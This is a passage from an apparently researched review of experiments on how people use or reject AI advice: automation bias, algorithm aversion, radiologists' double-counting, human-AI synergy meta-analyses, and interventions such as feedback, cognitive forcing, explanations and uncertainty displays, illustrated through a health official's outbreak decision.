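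The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In the pathology experiment, a ten-second countdown left the rate of negative consultations at 7%. But the specialists gave more weight to the AI when they were hurried, and their average error in the cases where it misled them rose from 19 percentage points to 28. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a 30-second limit barely changed how often people followed wrong advice (72% with the limit, 75% without). Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced reliance. The effect may depend on whether reading the advice is quicker than doing the task.

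Findings about confidence are mixed, partly because researchers measure it at different times. Pathologists who were confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, while those who were confident after seeing its estimate relied on it more. In Bond's experiment, confidence predicted accuracy only among the cardiology fellows. A hospital or ministry therefore learns little from someone's confidence in a decision they made with an AI's help, because the AI may have caused it.

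Paying participants for accuracy had no consistent effect in Beck and colleagues' experiment. In Shaw and Nave's, participants rejected wrong advice twice as often when they received both payment and feedback. The tasks were very different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that feedback had a larger effect than payment. That would be a problem for decisions under deep uncertainty, where feedback is late, ambiguous or missing.

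### From planted errors to ordinary use

Planting errors is the best way to find out whether wrong advice causes wrong decisions. Researchers can show the same case to some people with right advice and to others with wrong advice, and any average difference in their decisions must come from the advice. Planting errors is also practical, because if a system is wrong once in a hundred cases, researchers would need thousands of ordinary cases to observe a few dozen mistakes.

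These experiments can't show how much harm a system does in practice, because the researchers choose how often it fails. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to a chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by about 14 when it was wrong. The gains and losses would cancel out if the chatbot were right 36% of the time. It was right about half of the time, so people with access averaged 51% accuracy, compared with 46% for people without it. If the chatbot were right 95% of the time and people responded to its advice in the same way, access would raise accuracy by about 23 points.

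Laboratory experiments may understate how often people follow wrong advice in practice. Parasuraman's work suggests that someone who has seen a system succeed a thousand times may check it less than someone who has just seen it fail three times in ten. The experiments could also overstate the rate. Researchers can plant errors in cases that people would otherwise get right, while real systems often fail on hard cases, where the person might have been wrong anyway. Doctors with a real patient can also order another test, ask a colleague or wait a day, and they have stronger reasons to do so. No single correction factor converts the laboratory figures into rates for a hospital, let alone a health ministry.

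The experiments also require tasks that have a right answer. The students could read the gauges and the radiologists could examine the image, so those who followed the machine disregarded better evidence. The official in the third week of an outbreak has no better evidence to check the advice against.

The official, like the participants in the heart-sound experiment, faces the difficulty of noticing when a machine is being used outside the conditions in which it worked. Most of the participants didn't notice, even though they had a skill of their own to compare it with. The official has no record of success with this virus, so when she disagrees with the forecast, she has even less basis for judging which of them is wrong. But unlike the participants, she knows that the system's record comes from other diseases, so she can doubt it before she sees it fail.

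## Experiments in which people reject good advice

The health official has reason to doubt the forecast, but if the forecast is right, acting on that doubt will make her decision worse. Psychologists say people show algorithm aversion when they prefer human judgment to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate. To study it, psychologists offer participants a model that is more accurate than their own forecasts and see who turns it down.

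### After people see a model err

In the first of five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people played the part of a business school's admissions officer. They saw eight facts about each of several real past applicants, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted how each applicant had later ranked among classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Participants then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more applicants, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the applicant's actual rank.

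Three of the four groups first practiced on 15 applicants and learned the right answer after each one. One group saw only the model's predictions, one made only their own, and one did both. People who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose the model. Seeing their own mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to choose their own predictions.

The model's errors were large, about 23 percentiles on average, but participants who saw both sets of predictions made larger ones, about 27. The result also held in a second task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers, where participants' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters perform saw the model do better. Dietvorst and colleagues found that even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had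 not seen it perform, although in one experiment the difference could have been due to chance.

It was reasonable to lose some confidence in the model, because the researchers had described it as sophisticated and participants may well have expected smaller errors. Their mistake was that, after seeing the model's record, they were about as confident in their own forecasts as in the model's, although the model was better. Most of those who were equally confident in both chose the human forecasts.

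### When people prefer the algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) seems to show the opposite, because participants relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, saw a figure of 163 pounds, and guessed again. Some were told that the figure came from other people and the rest that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged earlier participants' guesses. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the figure when they thought an algorithm had produced it, and 30% when they thought people had. Participants also relied more on the algorithm when they predicted the chart positions of songs and whether one stranger would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict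 the attraction result, and on average they expected people to prefer human advice.

The findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg's participants never learned how accurate the advice was, while Dietvorst's became less willing to use the model after seeing its errors. Dietvorst's participants who had not seen those errors either preferred the model or were roughly indifferent.

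The experiments also offered different alternatives to the algorithm. Logg and colleagues mostly compared it with other people, and Dietvorst and colleagues mostly with the participant's own judgment. To test whether this mattered, Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without any feedback. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own. So some apparent distrust of algorithms is confidence in one's own judgment. That can't explain all of it, because in Dietvorst's last experiment people chose between the model and a stranger, and seeing the model's errors still made them less likely to choose it.

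People can also prefer algorithmic advice to a person's and still use too little of it. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that an algorithm had combined 314 people's guesses. An average of that many guesses is usually far better than one person's, so participants should have adopted it almost entirely, but they gave it a weight of only 0.34. They gave a single stranger's guess a weight of 0.24, when about 0.5 would have been best. Compared with the best weight for each, they underused the algorithm's advice more than the stranger's.

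Seventy national security professionals relied little on advice from either source. They were asked, for example, whether Britain would begin the formal process of leaving the European Union by July 2017, which is closer to the official's problem than guessing a weight. When the advice was labelled as an algorithm's, their forecasts were less accurate than those of members of the public who received the same advice. This is weak evidence that the professionals were wrong to resist the advice, because the comparison rests on three events and the advice gave only a 12% chance to one that happened.

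### Why people reject algorithms when the future is hardest to predict

*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports the experiments most relevant to deep uncertainty. In nine studies with 4,820 participants, people were less willing to use even the best possible algorithm when the outcome it forecast was less predictable.

Their explanation is diminishing sensitivity to error, which means that each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before. As Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes it, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between being off by 10 and being off by 12. In a follow-up, Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People’s Preferences for Predictions*, writes the penalty a person feels as

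$$P(e)=e^{\alpha},\qquad 0<\alpha<1,$$

where $e$ is the size of the error. If $\alpha$ is one half, the penalty is the square root of the error, so missing by 9 feels only three times as bad as missing by 1.

Suppose the official and an algorithm both forecast how many hospital beds an outbreak will need, and the best possible forecast is 100. The algorithm always gives 100. The official is less accurate and is equally likely to say 90 or 110. In a predictable flu season, the true number is equally likely to be 99 or 101. With an unpredictable virus, it is equally likely to be 91 or 109. The official has no information about which it will be.

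| Situation | Forecaster | Possible errors (beds) | Average error | Average penalty felt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable season | Algorithm | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Predictable season | Official | 9 or 11 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Unpredictable virus | Algorithm | 9 | 9 | 3.0 |
| Unpredictable virus | Official | 1 or 19 | 10 | 2.7 |

The algorithm has the smaller average error in both situations, but someone who feels errors this way will prefer the algorithm in the flu season and the official when the virus is unpredictable. The official is no more skilled in the second case, but she now comes within one bed of the right answer half the time by luck, while the algorithm can no longer come close. Someone who judged forecasts by their squared error, a common standard for building statistical models, would favour the algorithm by the same margin both times (1 against 101, then 81 against 181).

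Dietvorst and Bharti tested several parts of this account. In one experiment, people would pay more to upgrade to a model with a better chance of a perfect forecast than to other models with the same average performance and expected earnings. In others, participants chose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. They chose their own more often as the task became less predictable, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. They thought their own predictions were more likely to be perfect, and they cared more about that than about average performance.

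These people do not seem to have misunderstood averages. In a later study, Dietvorst showed 250 people how many spotted petals each of 35 flowers had. The average was 3.2 and the most common number was 5. When he asked them to predict the next flower, 68% gave an answer within half a petal of 5, the number most likely to be exactly right. In two similar studies, people who scored higher on a short numeracy test were more likely to predict the most common value. Participants earned no money for these predictions, though, and Dietvorst acknowledges that people may interpret a request for a prediction as a request to be exactly right. The 2020 experiments, where choosing the worse forecaster could lower a participant's earnings, are better evidence that the preference affects decisions.

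People may also judge an algorithm against a target instead of comparing it with human judgment. Chicago Booth describes a study in which people learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal, then stuck with human forecasting even though they believed the algorithm would do better. This explanation leads to the same prediction about unpredictable domains, where even the best algorithm will often miss a demanding target.

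Preferring a chance of perfection is sensible when only a perfect answer wins, as in a contest to guess the number of sweets in a jar. But a shortage of 19 hospital beds probably does at least twice as much harm as a shortage of 9, so an official who chose the forecaster with more near-perfect answers would be accepting worse shortages.

Many people want a human veto because they expect a person to be more cautious than a machine. The people in these experiments gave up some average performance for a chance at the best outcome, whereas someone who follows maxmin expected utility gives it up to avoid the worst case. Only forecasting errors were at stake, however, and they might be more careful with lives.

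Dietvorst and Bharti could identify the best possible algorithm because they controlled how unpredictable each task was. Nobody can identify the best algorithm for a new virus this way, and the official may be right to reject a system fitted to other diseases. But diminishing sensitivity would lead her to favour her own judgment even if the system were the best possible. Her reluctance to use it is therefore poor evidence that it is unsuitable.

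### Cadets and aircraft

Experiments that offer only good advice can't show whether the people who reject it would also accept bad advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave people both good and bad advice. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were about the same age and had attended university.

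Kahn and colleagues gave members of the public and cadets 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a picture guide, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. The researchers counted rejections of right advice much more often, in 45.1% of the public's trials and 44.4% of the cadets'.

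These percentages appear to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. When the advice was wrong, the public followed it about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%, after statistical adjustment. The count of rejections also seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice, who had nothing to reject. If half the trials had right advice, that count would mean the cadets rejected it nearly nine times in ten, which is hard to believe of people who identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly on their own.

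A rough correction is possible if first answers in these rounds were as accurate as they were during practice. On that assumption, cadets who began with the wrong answer rejected right advice from the AI about half the time, and the public did so about 80% of the time. Cadets who began with the right answer followed wrong advice about a tenth of the time, and the public about a third. Rejecting right advice is still the more common mistake in both groups, but with this correction the cadets make both mistakes less often than the public. Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that the two groups were equally reluctant to follow right advice may therefore result from how they counted.

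The comparison also can't show that military training protected the cadets. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become far more familiar. The public got only 52% of the practice aircraft right, hardly better than guessing, and people who can't do a task have good reason to take advice. The difference in following wrong advice remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI, but they didn't adjust for every difference between the groups.

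The cadets did respond to information about the quality of the advice. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. Members of the public changed their answers at almost the same rate in both cases.

### Radiologists who double-count

Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues showed more than 225 radiologists the predictions of an AI trained on about 250,000 X-rays. Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that the AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists. Most of them would have improved by copying it, yet seeing its predictions did not raise their accuracy on average.

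The radiologists' assessments moved towards the AI's predictions, but their average accuracy did not change. They became more accurate when the AI made a confident prediction, especially that a patient did not have a condition, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain.

The researchers compared the radiologists' judgments with those Bayes' rule would produce and found two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction less weight than its accuracy deserved, which the researchers call AI neglect. They also treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

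The second error is double-counting. Suppose that 10% of patients like this one have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that is six times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. The odds rise to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. The AI also reports 40%, because it has detected the same shadow and nothing else. Its report contains no new information, so the radiologist should stay at 40%. If she treats it as a second, independent sign, she multiplies the odds by six again and reaches 36 to 9, or 80%.

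In this example, the AI was uncertain, but its report still made her much too confident. Double-counting is less harmful when the AI gives a negative answer that is both confident and correct, because double-counting then pushes her further towards the right answer.

Fact-checkers in a separate experiment also gave too little weight to an AI, sometimes overriding it when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. Moehring said the main cause was overconfidence in their own information. Radiologists weighed their own readings about right but undervalued the AI's. Telling radiologists how accurate the AI is might help them, but the fact-checkers would also need to learn how often they themselves are wrong.

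The official can't measure how much the outbreak forecast overlaps with what she already knows, but she can ask what it was based on. If her own view of school closures comes from the same influenza studies that the developers used, the system's agreement with her should add little to her confidence.

### The same recommendation under two labels

In an experiment published in *PNAS Nexus*, Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos asked education experts to grade student work after seeing a recommended grade. They gave two groups identical recommendations, but told one group that these came from an AI and the other that they came from a human grader. Parker (2026), in *Humans Monitoring AI*, reports that the "equity gap" in grading was 22% larger when the recommendations were attributed to an AI, a relative figure that does not show how large either gap was. By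 her account, experts raised a harsh grade by more when they thought a machine had recommended it.

Logg and colleagues also changed only the label, and their participants gave the advice more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. The results may differ because those participants were making their own estimates and looking for help, while the graders were experts reviewing another grader's work. If so, people may be more likely to overrule a machine when asked to oversee it than when asked to consult it, even if the advice is the same.

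### Why changing trust cannot fix both errors

The same person can rely on a machine too much in one case and too little in another. In the mammogram experiment, radiologists followed ratings that were wrong, and in the X-ray experiment, radiologists underused an AI that was better than most of them. Within a single case, a radiologist can give the AI too little weight and also double-count the evidence that she and the AI both used. Encouraging her to trust it more would correct the first error but make the second worse.

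A general change in trust moves over-reliance and under-reliance in opposite directions. Suppose the official makes 100 yes-or-no decisions, and a training course makes her ten percentage points more likely to accept any recommendation, right or wrong. If the machine is right in 90 cases, she accepts nine more right recommendations (less under-reliance) and one more wrong one (more over-reliance), a net gain of eight correct decisions. If it is right in only 40, she accepts four more right ones and six more wrong ones, a net loss of two.

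She might accept that trade with a well-tested machine. But when the virus is new, she doesn't know whether the machine is right 90% of the time or 40%, so she can't tell whether trusting it more would help. She could reduce both errors only by judging better which recommendations to accept.

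## Experiments on improving the use of advice

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. Researchers have tried to help people judge which recommendations to accept by making them think first, explaining the AI's reasoning, showing its uncertainty and changing what it recommends.

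### Better than the person, or better than both

Every experiment in the analysis reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. Some measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each comparison to a common scale called Hedges' g:

$$g \approx \frac{\text{mean score together} - \text{mean score of the better one alone}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}.$$

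The full formula adds a correction for small samples. Suppose scores on a task have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the AI alone scores 80% and people with its help score 75%, g is −0.5.

The experiments yielded 370 such comparisons. On average g was −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07, which would be a loss of about two points on the task just described. When Vaccaro and colleagues compared the combinations with people alone, g was 0.64 in favour of the combinations. So the AI usually helped the people who used it, but scores would have been higher on average if the better of the two had done each task alone. The 0.64 may be too high, because statistical tests suggested that studies in which AI helped people were more likely to be published. The same tests gave no sign of this problem for the −0.23.

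The results depended heavily on who was better alone. Where people were better than the AI, combining them produced synergy (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Two tasks from a single paper show the contrast, because the researchers used the same design, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
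|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people overrode the AI when it was right more often than they corrected it when it was wrong, by about 4 in every 100 cases. With the birds, corrections outnumbered harmful overrides by about 17 in 100. Because the AI was wrong about only 27 birds in 100, people must have caught most of its mistakes.

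Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. They did not test this, but it is plausible, since someone who gets only 55% of yes-or-no questions right has little basis for choosing which of the AI's answers to reject. If they are right, a human veto improves accuracy mainly on tasks where the AI is weaker than the person, whereas organisations tend to adopt AI for tasks where it is stronger. AI systems have improved greatly since 2023 and have probably overtaken people on many tasks.

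The average is a poor predictor of how any single system will perform, because about 98% of the variation between the results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. Tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options showed losses (g = −0.27), while tasks in which they created something, such as text or an image, showed gains (g = 0.19), though the gains are based on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that most experiments counted every error equally. A person who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth including if they prevent a few disastrous mistakes.

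The official can't simply hand her decision to the better forecaster, because nobody has yet scored either of them on this virus.

### What outcome feedback seems to add

In the pooled experiments, neither showing people an explanation of the AI's answer nor telling them its confidence made a significant difference. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that participants had no chance to learn how to use this information. They re-examined the 74 papers that reported the experiments. In a typical experiment, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers reported giving outcome feedback, that is, telling people the right answer after each case.

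Berger and colleagues estimated synergy separately for experiments with and without feedback:

| What participants received | Estimated g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The hotel example illustrates the proposed mechanism. Suppose the AI says a review is fake because it contains many exclamation marks. Someone who learns the correct answer after each review may notice after 20 reviews that the AI is often wrong when it gives this reason, and start to override it in those cases. Without the answers, they would see the exclamation marks only as another reason to believe the AI.

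None of the studies randomised feedback, so these estimates compare experiments with different tasks, participants and AI systems. Researchers who give feedback may also choose tasks on which people can do well. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, one of the papers with feedback, deliberately used AI systems about as accurate as the participants. Synergy is easier to achieve in that case than when the AI is much more accurate. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis with each of the factors Vaccaro's team had recorded, and the direction of the results did not change, but differences that nobody recorded could still have affected the results.

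The most encouraging estimate, for explanations with feedback, comes from 24 comparisons, and its interval includes zero. Bansal and colleagues' randomised comparison also counts against it. Their participants did no better with explanations than with the AI's confidence alone, and explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

Some evidence from within experiments suggests that people learn from feedback. In the three studies that provided data on each case in order, Berger and colleagues found that participants came to side with a better AI over time only if they had informative signals. Shaw and Nave's result with feedback and payment also suggests this, though their design can't separate the effects of the two. A trial that randomised feedback alone would be cheap to run and more informative than another re-analysis.

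### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is meant to change how people approach each recommendation without giving them any answers. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), it originated in fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty judgments.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely weigh each AI recommendation and instead adopt a general rule, such as "the AI is usually right". People who follow such a rule may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent and never examine the explanation's content.

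The researchers showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. Some people worked alone. Others saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of these also saw a warning when the AI was uncertain. The rest had one of three forcing procedures: they had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice before seeing it and then decide whether to change that choice.

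People in the forcing groups followed wrong suggestions less often than those who saw the suggestion and explanation at once, but they still followed some in cases they would probably have got right alone. The benefit was larger for people who score high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. People least liked the procedures that protected them best, so a busy office would probably drop those procedures.

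Reducing over-reliance is not enough to justify forcing, because thinking harder can also lead people to reject right advice. Forcing has not always reduced reliance on wrong advice either. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 participants predicted violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing procedures failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. In the heart-sound experiment, answering first made no difference overall.

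The results may differ because a photograph of a meal contains most of what people need to find the answer, so looking longer helps, while a patient's file doesn't show whether he will become violent. The official's problem is more like predicting violence, since half an hour of careful thought will not tell her how readily children pass on the virus.

Forcing might help her more with value judgments. If she writes down how many weeks of schooling she would give up for 100 hospital beds before the AI recommends closure, she is less likely to adopt the developers' answer without realizing it. None of these experiments tested this, because their tasks didn't involve values on which people could disagree.

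Answering first also changes the order in which people see the evidence, and someone who has just read an answer may look mainly for signs that support it. In a 2026 experiment by Orson Xu and colleagues, covered in the article from Columbia DBMI, nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI. Both laypeople and physicians deferred more when the AI's suggestion came first, and the effect was especially strong among physicians who read the AI's explanation first.

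This is good evidence that order affects deference, though not that answering first improves decisions. Few experiments have tested other ways of controlling when people see advice. Of the 370 comparisons that Berger and colleagues coded, 114 came from designs in which people answered first, but only eight came from designs in which people could request advice and eight from designs with a fixed delay.

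*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) makes the more basic criticism that cognitive forcing delays the machine's recommendation, but the explanation still covers only the decision the machine recommends. The paper proposes "hypothesis-driven" support, which helps people examine the possibilities they are considering. The official could ask for the evidence for and against the idea that children spread the virus at school, and would not be shown an 80% estimate to agree or disagree with. This suits her problem better than a recommendation does, but it is a proposal, and she would still need a way to weigh the evidence.

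### Explanations people can check

In Xu's experiment, laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI gave a correct answer with an explanation, and fell by about 21% when it gave a wrong answer with an explanation. If both figures are percentage points, laypeople would gain overall if the AI were right more than about 62% of the time. Physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave a wrong answer with a convincing explanation, though medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu suggests that doctors can compare an explanation with what they already know, whereas laypeople may treat it as part of the evidence.

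Explanations help most when they make the AI's answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with an AI that suggested the exit. An explanation could highlight the AI's route. In a large maze, following a highlighted route is much quicker than finding one. According to *AI Watchdog*, across the paper's five studies, with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task.

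An explanation helps when it makes an AI's answer quick enough to check. Suppose the AI is wrong one time in ten and each mistake takes ten minutes to fix. People who accept its answers unchecked then lose an average of one minute per answer. If checking means solving the whole problem again, which takes five minutes, it is sensible to accept the answer. If an explanation cuts the check to 30 seconds, checking becomes worthwhile. But if the problem takes only 20 seconds to solve, the explanation adds nothing, because people can check the answer by solving the problem themselves.

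On this view, people who ignore a long explanation aren't necessarily being lazy, and urging them to read it will do little. Designers should look for answers that people can verify quickly. *AI Watchdog* cites a promising example, a system that divided a data analysis into steps and assumptions people could edit, which made them better able to verify and steer the result.

An explanation of the outbreak forecast could likewise list its assumptions. The official would see that the figure for transmission between children came from influenza, which might be the most useful information on the screen. She could check the figure's source, but nobody knows whether the figure holds for the new virus, and no explanation makes that easy to verify.

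### Showing the machine's uncertainty

Uncertainty displays are meant to help people follow the AI when it is confident and rely on themselves when it isn't. *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 201 people who identified 32 photographs of plants and animals. Participants chose one of six labels for each photograph, saw the AI's ranking of the labels, and chose again. About half also saw the AI's probability for each label, with a coloured bar.

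Participants got 36% of the photographs right before they saw the AI's ranking. Afterwards, those who saw only the ranking got 52% right, and those who also saw the probabilities got 57%. Always choosing the AI's first label would have given 59%. Seeing the AI's output closed most of the gap between people and the AI, but neither group did better than the AI alone.

Showing people the probabilities also made their confidence more accurate. They were about five percentage points more confident than their results justified when they saw the ranking alone, but only about one point when they saw the probabilities. Participants who knew more about the subject became less confident when they saw the probabilities, which Subramanian and colleagues consider appropriate.

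Other results are mixed. Subramanian and colleagues cite several experiments in which information about uncertainty increased accuracy and one in which a bar graph had no effect. They also cite evidence that novices relied too much on a system's recommendations, especially when it displayed its uncertainty. Another finding they cite is that such displays can help people trust an AI at the right times but raise accuracy only if people know things that the AI doesn't. Without such knowledge, people who learn that the AI is unsure can only guess.

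The probabilities shown with the photographs described the AI's uncertainty about the labels it had suggested, but not the chance that all of them were wrong. For 5 of the 32 photographs, the right label was not among the AI's five suggestions, so the researchers added it as a sixth, with a probability below 1%. In those cases the display pointed people away from the right answer.

The same thing could happen if the official asked her vendor to replace the 80% with a range. A range of 72% to 88%, calculated from influenza data, would reflect how much influenza outbreaks vary. It would look like an honest statement of uncertainty but leave out the most important doubt, which is whether influenza is the right comparison.

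### A traffic light for doctors

People can also judge a recommendation with the help of other AI systems. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that combined this kind of second opinion with a reminder that the first system makes mistakes. In the trial, 72 doctors who had trained in using AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

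One group also saw a "nudge" that consisted of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light for each case. The light's colour depended on three language models' average confidence that the recommendation was correct. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, which reproduces the trial's registry entry, the light was red if this average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

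Reviewers who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with planted errors, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. That would be a large effect for a simple addition to a screen, which did not require the doctors to wait or answer first.

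The trial has not shown that the nudge would help in a hospital. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so doctors could have improved their scores by becoming more sceptical of all of them. The same scepticism might do harm with a system that is right 95% of the time. To rule this out, Qazi and colleagues would need to report the scores for right and wrong recommendations separately, or repeat the trial with fewer errors. The design also can't show which of the two parts worked. With 72 doctors, the true effect could be much smaller than 7.6 points.

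This method may also work better on planted errors than on ChatGPT's own. Another language model might easily notice a mistake that a researcher inserted into a good answer. But other models may share ChatGPT's own mistakes, because developers train them on much of the same text. One of the three models that set the colour was GPT-5.1 itself.

In the outbreak, the main danger would be shared mistakes. Three models trained on the influenza literature could all make the same mistake, agree completely, and turn the light green. The only accuracy figure available for the first part of the nudge would come from other diseases.

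### Recommendations that target human mistakes

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) changes the recommendation itself, whereas the remedies described so far try to improve how people respond to it. Developers usually build an algorithm to recommend what would be best if everyone followed it. But people override some recommendations, so an algorithm can do more good by focusing on cases where they need help.

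Suppose five job applicants share a personality type, which only the algorithm knows. Two are engineers, and both are good. The other three applied for other jobs, and only one of them is good. The manager knows which job each applicant wants and always hires engineers, but can't tell good applicants from bad ones in other roles.

Three of the five applicants are good, so a standard algorithm recommends hiring everyone of this type. A manager who follows it makes three right decisions out of five. A "complementary" algorithm ignores the engineers, because the manager will hire them anyway, and recommends against hiring applicants of this type because most of the others are bad. If the manager overrides it for the engineers and follows it for the rest, she makes four right decisions. If she follows it every time, she rejects all five applicants, including both engineers, and makes only two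 right decisions.

McLaughlin and Spiess ran a larger version of this game with 1,083 online participants, who each made 25 hiring decisions. Participants were right 69.5% of the time without recommendations, 76.2% with a standard algorithm, and 81.6% with the complementary algorithm. The best algorithm could achieve 76% alone, so participants did about as well as it did when they had the standard algorithm and better when they had the complementary one.

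This is one of the clearer demonstrations of synergy, and participants achieved it without outcome feedback. But the researchers gave them an explanation of the algorithm and a chart showing exactly how job, personality and ability were related. In ordinary work, people would have to learn those things from experience. Of the 961 participants who received recommendations, 376 incorrectly answered at least one question about how their algorithm worked, and the results for that group were noisy and mostly not significant.

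To design such recommendations for real decisions, developers need to know where people make mistakes and whether they will follow the advice in those cases. They can use past decisions made without an algorithm to estimate the mistakes, but not to learn whether people would follow its advice. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore assume that a recommendation never pushes people in the opposite direction, and that introducing the algorithm doesn't worsen the decisions people make for themselves.

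Their central assumption concerns a number, $\kappa$. It says that people are at least $\kappa$ times as likely to follow a recommendation when their own decision would have been wrong as when it would have been right. If both kinds of error are equally costly, the algorithm should recommend reversing a decision that people usually make in a certain kind of case when the share of mistakes among those decisions is at least

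$$\frac{1}{1+\kappa}.$$

Suppose loan officers have rejected 100 similar applicants, 40 of whom would have repaid. If advice to approve would change half of the officers' decisions, whether those were right or wrong, $\kappa$ is 1 and the threshold is 50%. The advice would correct 20 mistakes and create 30, so the algorithm should not give it. If the advice would instead change half of their wrong decisions and a quarter of their right ones, $\kappa$ is 2 and the threshold falls to 33%. The advice would then correct 20 mistakes and create 15.

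McLaughlin and Spiess allow for uncertainty about the compliance pattern by choosing the recommendations with the best worst-case result across all the patterns that fit their assumptions, the same cautious reasoning as in maxmin expected utility. The guarantee fails if $\kappa$ is lower than the designer thinks, which could easily happen. People can be most stubborn where they are most mistaken, and in the X-ray experiment the radiologists became less accurate when the AI's prediction was uncertain. A designer can replace some of the assumptions with evidence by randomising recommendations and recording what people do, but this requires many similar cases and observed outcomes.

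The approach also depends on knowing which past decisions were mistakes. A bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether those it rejected would have. A health ministry has no list of earlier decisions about this virus, so a designer could not tell which of the official's tendencies to correct.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

Berger and colleagues, who argue for feedback, caution that it helps people learn only if it is accurate and prompt. They draw on *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (2015) by the psychologist Robin Hogarth, with Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer. The paper distinguishes the setting in which people learn something from the setting in which they use it. A learning environment is "kind" if the two match closely and "wicked" if they don't.

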